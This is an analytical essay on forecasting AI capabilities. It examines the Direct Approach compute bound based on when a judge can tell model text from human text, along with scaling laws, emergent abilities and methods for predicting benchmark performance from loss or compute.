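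Where people fall on the loss scale depends only on their score, even if their contest with models was unfair, as some readers thought. The objections are still good ones against the claim that models predict more skilfully. In the discussion under *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, one commenter argued that the contest reveals little about people's true ability relative to a model's. Another replied that what matters about a calculator is what it does in normal use, whether or not it would win a fair arithmetic contest against a person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model may win because it stores more general knowledge than any person. Drawing on research on reading, Oh and Linzen (2026) also argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than people do, and that this is why the models' predictions have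 become worse at explaining how people read.

Models passed people at predicting text long before they matched them at work, so the human prediction score is a poor marker for a forecast. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* (Mahoney) treated predicting text as well as a person as equivalent to solving artificial intelligence, which was once a reasonable view. GPT-2 small met that standard but wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including names and facts that few people know.

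If people predict the next token worse than a model with 117 million parameters, much of the range of model sizes used to fit the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws lies beyond human level at that task. The formulas fitted the results both below and above human level without a bend there. This doesn't show whether progress at other tasks also continues smoothly past human level.

### Treating the floor as human level

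In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Direct Approach described below, used the entropy of English as the threshold for human-level performance. Barnett chose Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character over the upper bound, reasoning that people can understand English well without being good at guessing letters. Barnett then drew straight lines through the best published results on several benchmarks over time and found where they crossed that value. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed the crossing date by a few years at most.

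Barnett also cited a 2017 estimate that human-level performance corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 12 per word. Shlegeris and colleagues reject that estimate. The 2017 team had asked people to rate how human sentences seemed, fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of models that were weak even then, and extended the curve far beyond those models.

The larger problem with treating the entropy of the text (E in the scaling law) as human level is that a model with that loss would predict the text perfectly. Barnett conceded that such a model would technically be superhuman. A linear extrapolation of loss over time eventually reaches E, but under the scaling law, reaching it takes infinite compute. Barnett later concluded that human-level loss must be slightly above E. The Direct Approach is an attempt to calculate how far above.

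### From excess loss to a number of tokens

Barnett and Besiroglu measure a model's distance from human performance by its k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell its output from a human expert's. They illustrate this with chess, using moves in place of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognize a program's play, and nearly all games end sooner, the program will usually pass for a grandmaster in any one game. It should then play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

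To connect k to the loss, let p be the true probability of each next token in human text, and let q be the probability the model gives it. If E equals the entropy of the text, the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of ln(p/q) over human text.

An ideal judge who knows both p and q starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text. After each token, the judge adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds that a person wrote it. If a person did write it, the log-odds rise by D per token on average, so the reducible loss is also the average rate at which evidence builds up that the model didn't write the text. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, a log-odds of ±2.20.

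Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald's 1945 analysis of such tests supplies the last step. The average total evidence at the stopping point equals the average number of tokens times the average evidence per token. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so the average total is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. This gives

k ≈ 1.76 / D

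for the ideal judge. The result ignores any overshoot past the stopping point, which is a crude approximation when the judge needs only a few tokens. It also treats language as stationary and ergodic, roughly meaning that its statistics don't drift and that one long sample is representative of the whole. And D is the rate of evidence when the judge reads human text. When the judge reads model text the rate is a different divergence, with p and q swapped, which the loss does not measure. The two are close when the model is nearly perfect, unless it sometimes writes things that no person would.

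Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu divide each update by a constant slowdown factor s, so a human judge needs s times as many tokens:

k ≈ 1.76·s / D

They show that one gets the same average result by assuming the judge notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence.

Barnett and Besiroglu estimated the slowdown s and the k that human-level work requires by polling their colleagues at Epoch AI and averaging the answers, rather than deriving them from data. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for s, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for k. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* later used a median of 53 for s and an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k. Epoch AI based k on the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens on average, because automating science seemed the most likely way for software to transform the economy.

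### A worked example

With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats. An ideal judge would need 1.76/0.25, or about 7 tokens, to recognize its writing with 90% confidence. A judge 50 times slower would need about 350 tokens, less than a page.

Suppose human-level work means writing a 10,000-token paper that this slower judge cannot reliably identify as machine-written. The reducible loss would then have to fall to 50 × 1.76/10,000, or 0.0088 nats, about one twenty-eighth of Chinchilla's. Since reducible loss falls as C^−0.154, compute would have to grow by a factor of 28^6.5, or about 2.5 billion. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model would need roughly 10^33 FLOP.

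This puts human level at a loss of about 1.70 nats per token, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 and a floor of 1.69. A model at that level would typically give the right token a probability of about 18%, up from Chinchilla's 14%. Almost all the compute needed to reach it goes into lowering the loss by the last few hundredths of a nat.

With the constants refitted in 2024, the compute required for the same paper and the same judge falls by a factor of more than a hundred, to under 10^31 FLOP.

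The guesses about s and k matter even more. With the published constants, the compute requirement grows as (k/s)^6.5, so doubling the length of the paper multiplies the requirement by about 90, and a tenfold increase in length multiplies it by about 3 million. The table shows the requirement in FLOP for values near the edges of the polled ranges and for the values in the example.

| Length the text must pass for | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | 50 times slower | 290 times slower |
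|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 2 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 tokens | 5 × 10^37 | 10^33 | 10^28 |
| 140,000 tokens | 10^45 | 4 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^35 |

The smallest figure is below the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which did not transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu noticed that their distribution gave some probability to training runs that labs had already completed, so they shifted it upward.

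They had criticized Ajeya Cotra's earlier method, which was based on comparisons with the brain and evolution, because its estimates spanned over 20 orders of magnitude. But their own ranges for s and k give an 80% interval for compute about 18 orders of magnitude wide if the two vary independently, even with the scaling law held fixed. They argue that experiments could narrow this spread but can't test a biological analogy.

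The research group Convergence Analysis ran the authors' code with both sets of constants. Its *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with the published constants and 10^34 with the refit. The refit moved the median date ten years earlier. Both medians are higher than the worked example's figure, mainly because the polled ranges center on a k of about 20,000 tokens.

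### Does passing for an expert show competence?

Some critics asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are so bad at predicting tokens. Barnett replied that the Direct Approach depends on people's ability to recognize text, not their ability to predict it, and the two can give very different results.

The argument needs indistinguishability to be sufficient for competence, but not necessary for it. The reason to think it is sufficient is that a judge could detect any defect in a model's work. That is convincing if the judge is good enough and the human text used as the standard is also good. Barnett gave an example in 2021 that shows why the quality of the human text matters. If a model that imitates the web perfectly were asked to continue a text announcing a proof of P = NP, it would probably produce a crank's proof or a hoax, because that is what usually follows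 such an announcement. The standard therefore has to be expert writing, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to general text, mostly from the web.

The first condition conflicts with the slowdown factor. A slower judge takes longer to catch the model, so the formula gives a lower compute requirement. In the table, replacing a judge who is 10 times slower than ideal with one who is 290 times slower cuts the requirement for a 10,000-token paper by more than nine orders of magnitude. The paper is no better, but the weaker judge overlooks more, possibly including errors that make it worthless. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to have tools and unlimited time, which would bring s down toward 1. But at s = 1 the requirement is about 10^44 FLOP, too high to be useful. The bound is therefore informative only with a weak judge, when the inference to competence is least safe. I think this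 is the method's most serious weakness.

It would matter less if people overlooked only irrelevant evidence, such as slightly unusual frequencies of common words. An ideal judge would use those frequencies, though they have no bearing on whether the science is right. This is possible and would justify a large s, but nobody has shown it.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant and recommended publication in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, but raised other doubts. One is that judges who know they update too slowly could estimate their own slowdown and correct for it. This would work for a judge who sees all the evidence and reacts too weakly, but not for one who never notices most of it, so the two versions of the slowdown model differ here even though they agree on average. Sempere also suspects that people make outright errors, reading evidence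 for one side as evidence for the other.

Sempere also questions the assumption that judges stop close to their confidence threshold. A model might write flawlessly for thousands of tokens and then make one obvious slip, like an image generator that draws a hand with six fingers. The judge would then jump from doubt to near-certainty in a single step, which an average rate of evidence describes badly.

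The method may also not apply to new discoveries. Sempere wonders whether texts that contain them fit the ergodic assumption, and other critics have argued that an important paper lies outside the distribution of earlier papers, so a good imitator may only rehash known work. Barnett called this a good point, but answered that the method is meant to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text, and that even early chatbots wrote original poems. That seems right for poems, since a model can learn to produce new text that resembles old text. But a paper's value often depends on whether its claims are true, and a judge can't always determine that by reading.

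### An answer that depends on a hundredth of a nat

The derivation assumes that E is the true entropy of the text. Critics objected that E is only the loss that one type of model approaches on one kind of data. Barnett agreed, but argued that E would converge on the entropy for a sufficiently flexible family of models. He added that practical limits, such as how much text a model can take in at once, probably stop real models from reaching it.

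Small errors in E have large effects at this end of the curve. If the fitted E is 0.01 nats above the true entropy, the divergence can never fall below 0.01, however large the model. A judge who is 50 times slower than ideal will then identify the model after about 8,800 tokens on average, so the 10,000-token paper is impossible at any budget. If the fitted E is too low, the bound will be too high. The published and refitted values of E differ by 0.13, and Convergence Analysis lists a standard error of 0.03 for the refitted value alone. Both are several times larger than the 0.0088 nats that the example requires, so existing fits can't establish that the bound is finite, let alone that it is 10^33.

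Even if everything else holds, the required k is a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu call choosing it "extremely speculative". Most of the months of work behind a paper never appears in it, so one could argue for a k many times the paper's length, which would shift the answer by several orders of magnitude.

They proposed two ways to reduce the guesswork. To measure s, researchers would have volunteers read text one word at a time, from either a person or a model, and stop when they were 90% sure of the source. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and calibration. Comparing their stopping points with an ideal judge's would show the size of the slowdown and whether it stays constant across models. To learn about k, researchers could apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with what programs needed to master each game. Epoch AI later wrote that it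 still had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognize model text, and the first experiment looks like an inexpensive way to collect it.

### The bound beside the models of 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a ten-millionth of the 10^33 FLOP in the worked example. With the refitted constants, the gap is still more than 10,000-fold. Better methods account for part of the gap, because the bound is based on the efficiency of the 2022 recipe. Patel and Han's small-scale estimate is a 44-fold efficiency gain from 2019 to 2025. Even if all of that gain applied to frontier models, it would close the gap by less than two orders of magnitude.

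Under the published law, a 10^26 FLOP run with the 2022 recipe has a reducible loss of about 0.11 nats, and our slower judge would recognize its writing as a model's after about 800 tokens. Yet OpenAI's recent model, whose training compute is undisclosed, has begun to produce major results in mathematics. Models therefore seem to have become capable of some expert work well before they could pass for human over the length of a paper, as we would expect if imitation is harder. RL widens the gap between these abilities because it rewards correct answers whether or not they read like a person's.

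The comparison does not show how loose the bound is, because a loose bound and a very slow judge would give the same result. If real judges are 290 times slower than an ideal judge, the compute required for the same paper drops to 10^28 FLOP, and most of the gap to current models disappears after allowing for better methods.

Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound, and expected it to exceed the true requirement by at most a few orders of magnitude if current kinds of models remained dominant. To turn the bound into a central estimate, the interactive model reduced each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size. A bound of 10^33 FLOP becomes about 5 × 10^30. The choice of five sevenths is a judgment and isn't based on any measurement.

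An upper bound can still be useful to someone who thinks human-level work needs far more compute than the bound allows, because they have to identify which assumption fails. It gives no reason to doubt a much lower estimate. The bound is consistent with models doing expert work at 10^27 FLOP and also with models failing at 10^29. Only a failure at or above the bound would count against it, and no lab is near that scale.

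The bound also doesn't show that the training run is feasible. With the published constants, a compute-optimal run of 10^33 FLOP needs about 4 × 10^17 tokens, more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public human-written text. With the refitted constants, it still needs roughly ten times that stock.

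## Translating loss into task performance

Forecasters can avoid deciding which loss counts as human level by predicting task scores instead. However, the downstream scaling laws used to predict these scores fail much more often than scaling laws for loss, and simple arithmetic may explain why.

### How smooth loss can hide a jump

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly with probability p^100.

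| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 90% |

The per-step error rate falls steadily, by a factor of ten from each row to the next, but someone who saw only the finished tasks would record complete failure, then success about a third of the time, then near mastery. To go from 10% to 90% success, a model has to cut its per-step error rate roughly 20-fold, whether the task has 10 steps or 1,000. Longer tasks only shift this improvement to a higher range of per-step accuracy, from 79% to 99% with 10 steps and from 97.7% to 99.9% with 100.

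Independence is a strong assumption. If a model always gets the steps right in half the tasks and gets each step right 80% of the time in the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 90%, but it finishes half the tasks instead of almost none. Likewise, a model with 90% accuracy that notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one with 99% accuracy that fixes none. Models may therefore start to succeed earlier than the formula predicts, and their success rate may rise faster if they get better at catching mistakes as well as avoiding them.

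A new ability may also barely change the loss, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires a hard inference, such as working out the result of a long calculation, and that a model gives the right token a probability of 0.7%, for a loss of 5 nats. Mastering the inference brings that loss close to zero and lowers the average by about 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats. OpenAI and Anthropic publish losses to three decimal places at most, so a change this small could disappear in rounding. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement in loss over GPT-4.5 was 230 times as large. A model could also get the same 0.0005-nat reduction by improving its predictions of one token in ten by 0.005 nats each, without getting better at inference.

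*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for one class of transformers. If such a model can correctly and confidently copy an endless string of bits, however much of it the model is given, then for any long enough piece of the string there is another string that the model copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. Perplexity averages the loss over the whole string, so the wrong bit has little effect on it.

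All of this shows that loss can be a poor guide to ability, but not that it usually is. If models improve at hard inferences as they improve at everything else, average loss may be a good indicator of how well they make those inferences, even though hard inferences contribute almost nothing to the average.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models scored near zero on a test of adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did substantially better. Wei and colleagues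 concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

When models score at chance on a task, a larger model may still do better. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models both scored at chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance.

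Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. A test that gives credit only for an exact match can hide small improvements that add up. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models while the scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

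Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden jumps in task performance mainly to scoring. A model with a loss of ℓ per token typically gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with a probability of about e^(−nℓ). This is the 100-step calculation in another form. When ℓ falls smoothly as a power law, accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the published jumps quite well.

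*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped between model sizes, but the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a harsh enough measure.

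This is good evidence that many of the jumps came from the scoring, but weaker evidence that they don't matter, since someone who needs the right total gets little from an answer with four of its five digits correct. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes how the 2023 paper decided which BIG-Bench results counted as emergent. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not meet that paper's threshold for emergence.

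Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models trained on addition with a continuous measure, their largest loss on any single token. Models that differed only in their random starting point still fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add and those that had not. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that no transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the measure. Both tasks are artificial, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens in frontier models.

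### Thresholds and wrong answers

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and scores more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and evaluated each model on 12 benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

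On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of school mathematics problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores then climbed gradually. For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. Both also clearly improved once loss fell below that level. The Brier score had already been improving at higher losses, but the researchers point out that it can improve without the model getting better at the task.

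The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, so it can't be applied to another lab's loss curve. Scores improved gradually once they began to rise, so the surprising part of emergence is its timing, which earlier scores gave no hint of. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. Someone with only those models could have predicted performance on the other eight benchmarks but would have had no basis for predicting it on these four.

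Multiple-choice scoring also makes task performance harder to predict from training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each question followed compute in five model families. On a test of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they rescaled that probability to compare it only with the other listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

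A model can become steadily more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong, because its confidence in a wrong option has grown too. Suppose three successive models give the correct option probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and the most probable wrong option 0.5%, 3% and 3.5%. The first and third models answer correctly, but the second does not. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore also predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which ordinary scaling laws don't cover. The Brier score hardly helped, so the remedy that three of the same researchers proposed in 2023 has limits.

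### How well downstream laws predict

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) reported that average error over many tasks follows loss closely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the 46 individual tasks behind that result. It counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend at all.

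The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a conversation test, models trained on C4, a collection of web text, looked worse than models trained on RedPajama, another collection, when loss was measured on C4, but better when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared tasks used by two research groups. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

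A group at Apple got much better results by ignoring loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the paper first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. It fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict 12 benchmark scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged about 2 percentage points and was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for methods that predicted loss first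 and then converted it into accuracy. The paper attributes this difference to errors that compound between the two stages.

Krajewski and colleagues present their formula as an empirical fit, without a mechanism. But it has the same form as the formula in the 2023 argument about exact-match scoring, where the negative logarithm of accuracy is the number of tokens times a loss that falls as a power law. A longer answer increases A, which shifts the curve toward more compute without changing its shape.

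The formula also shows how a smooth curve can look like a jump when it includes few models. The two largest of the four GPT-3 models available for the 2023 tests differed 26-fold in parameters. If compute also grows 26-fold and α is 0.5 (chosen for illustration), accuracy rises from 5% in one model to 56% in the next.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. Three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained much more than others from a tenfold increase in compute.

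They then used these dimensions to predict performance on harder tasks. They accurately predicted GPT-4's success at agent tasks, which take a series of actions, using models weaker than GPT-3.5. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-shaped curve that they could fit using models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a fairly small open model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given pretraining budget after further training. Using about 7,000 model versions, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks that about 98% of scores should fall below. They fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. On hard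 mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve.

That test is less demanding than it sounds, because it covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, and each check looked only at the next three months of releases. A baseline that ignored compute and used one fixed score per benchmark was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Including compute therefore improves the predictions, but much of their apparent accuracy comes from benchmarks on which the best scores changed slowly.

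### Holding the training data fixed

The clearest link between loss and ability appears when models share the same training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models, called checkpoints. For each one they measured the loss on general text, L_x, and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y. The two were related by

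L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the network design generally moved it only a little, even between transformers and Mamba, a quite different kind of network, and changing the size of the model had little or no effect.

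*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern for several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, with all the runs falling on one curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it holds without testing it. They also point out that models with equal loss can have equal abilities even if nobody can predict those abilities.

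*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports the opposite case. It compares two series of models with the same design, trained on very different data. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on the same tests. Public models with equal loss on a task's own text also differed in how well they did the task. To address the rare-token problem, the paper proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a given ability.

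This makes it harder to infer abilities from the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published. The labs almost certainly changed their training data between generations, so two of their models could have the same loss on the same test text but differ in ability. A curve across generations may therefore combine models for which loss relates to ability differently. It's still reasonable to expect a model with a much lower loss to be more capable, but nobody has shown that a given loss corresponds to the same ability in 2026 as it did in 2023.

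### Why the results differ

| Work | What it predicts | Distance from the fitted data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Accuracy on 46 tasks, from loss | None: a check of the trend's shape | 39% of tasks fit |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks, from compute | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error about 2 points |
| Ruan and colleagues | Agent scores, from simpler benchmarks | From below GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Accurate for GPT-4 |
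| Zhang and colleagues | Highest scores to expect, from compute | Next period, same range of compute | Within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Loss on correct answers, from loss on general text | None: a check of the trend's shape | One curve per set of training data |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies predict different quantities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues predict the loss on correct answers, which still followed compute closely in the 2024 analysis of multiple-choice tests. Lourie and colleagues predict accuracy, which is calculated through the steps that weaken the relationship with compute. A scaling law can hold for the loss on a test even if no model scores above chance on it, as happened with Mamba on difficult science questions.

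Forecasts also depend on which runs are used to fit the formula. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This suits a developer who already has some success on a task and wants to predict the results of a larger run. But it leaves out the period when scores stay near chance before an ability appears, where sudden jumps make prediction hard. Krajewski and colleagues also report that extrapolation was reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task.

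Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares several formats for the same MMLU questions. When models chose a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation, but the best model scored 82.0%. When models were scored on the full text of each answer without seeing the options, scale explained 68%, but the best score fell to 57.7%. A format that combined the letter with the full answer explained 61% and kept the best score at 81.3%. Changing the format can therefore make MMLU considerably more predictable with little loss in the best score, and some of the 28 irregular tasks might become more predictable in the same way.

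Poorly tuned training also adds noise, especially in small models. In 2026 experiments on loss, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four training configurations at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Many downstream studies rely on small models that other people trained, probably without such thorough tuning.

Using more information than average loss also helps predict task performance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how a model's scores would develop during a training run. The network's inputs were the model's accuracy over the first 20% of the run and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future loss.

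Much of that advantage came from the early scores. On one set of science questions, a version of the network given only past accuracy had an error of 1.57 points, close to the full network's 1.41 and better than the 2.20 of a version that used average loss. Individual token losses did help a little, which supports the worry that averaging discards information. But the method works best when a model can already do some of the task, and there may be no early scores for an important new ability.

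### Abilities that no model has shown

To predict when an ability will appear, a forecaster might fit an S-shaped curve in which the success rate is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, k is the steepness of the curve, and m is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that the best model so far has tried 100 tasks and failed every one. Its true success rate is then probably below 3%, but that leaves almost everything open:

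| True success rate today | Steepness k | Extra compute for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 5 times |
| 3% | 1 | 3,000 times |
| One in a million | 5 | 580 times |
| One in a million | 1 | more than 10^13 times |

A hundred failures don't distinguish these cases or show that the curve rises at all. Adding smaller models that also fail every task doesn't help. This problem matters most for transformative AI, because when forecasts were most needed, models completely failed at most of the tasks that would transform science or the economy.

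Different training data, as well as more compute, can raise scores that have been stuck at chance. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models only on C4, the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code, so their scores on those tests could not be used to fit a scaling law. The models in the main experiment, whose training data included mathematics and code, had usable scores at similar compute budgets. A forecaster who had seen only the C4 models might have blamed their chance scores on a lack of scale rather than on the training data.

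When a model scores zero on a test, a larger test can sometimes reveal a small success rate, as happened with arithmetic in 2023. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. Researchers can easily test a model on 38,000 sums, but they can't run and grade 38,000 year-long research projects.

Another option is to track the loss on a correct answer, which can fall long before the score improves. However, researchers still need at least one model that scores above chance to learn which loss corresponds to which score. They also need a known correct answer to measure the loss on, which an unsolved scientific problem doesn't have.

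Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would emerge, using models that still performed at chance. They gave small models extra training on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the number of examples, they estimated the scale at which it would appear without extra training. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is probably the most direct answer to the missing-data problem so far, but a factor of four is less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The method also needs worked examples, which exist for school mathematics, but there are few complete records of how people made important discoveries.

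*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success on the narrower problem of predicting when an ability will appear during a training run. The researchers fixed a prediction rule using earlier runs, then applied it to ten new runs with a different configuration. The ability appeared within the predicted interval every time. The rule also gave no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability could not appear. Because they developed the rule on runs in which the same ability had appeared, it does not help predict an ability that has never appeared anywhere.

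According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

### Predicting from easier tasks

A new ability rarely consists of entirely new parts. A research project involves reading papers, writing code, designing experiments and checking results, and models already succeed at each of these often enough to measure. A forecaster could predict success at each part separately and combine the predictions. If the project needs n_i steps of type i, and a model gets each one right with probability p_i, the simplest estimate of the probability that the whole project succeeds is the product of all the p_i^(n_i).

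Suppose a model attempts an invented project with 40 coding steps, 50 reading steps and 10 decisions about experiments, and its accuracy per step is 99.9%, 99.5% and 80% respectively. It finishes the project about 8% of the time. Raising its accuracy on the decisions to 90% lifts success to about 26%, while making the coding perfect hardly changes it. A forecaster can use this calculation to identify the skill that is holding models back, even if no model has ever finished the project.

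Ruan and colleagues' prediction for GPT-4 is the best test of this approach among these studies, and it went well. Scores on simple benchmarks predicted performance on more complicated tasks, with programming skill mattering most for agents. But GPT-4 already existed when they made the prediction, and they used agent scores from weaker models to work out how much each skill should count. They showed that a forecaster can predict how well a stronger model will do something that weaker models can already partly do. If no model had been scored on an ability, the forecaster would have to guess how much each skill should count.

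*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a similar idea by having judges compare transcripts of models working on easier benchmarks, where scores were already close to the maximum. The comparisons helped predict how capable the models were. In science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the prediction errors did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the older ones used for calibration. This is encouraging, since one would expect easy tasks to become less informative as models improve.

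The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which were trained differently from earlier models and were suddenly much better at mathematics. So the approach worked for a steady increase in ability but did not predict the effect of a change in how developers produced it. Hard mathematics was also the clearest exception in the work by Zhang and colleagues. People may most want a forecast when a new training method arrives, but that seems to be when a forecast from components is least reliable.

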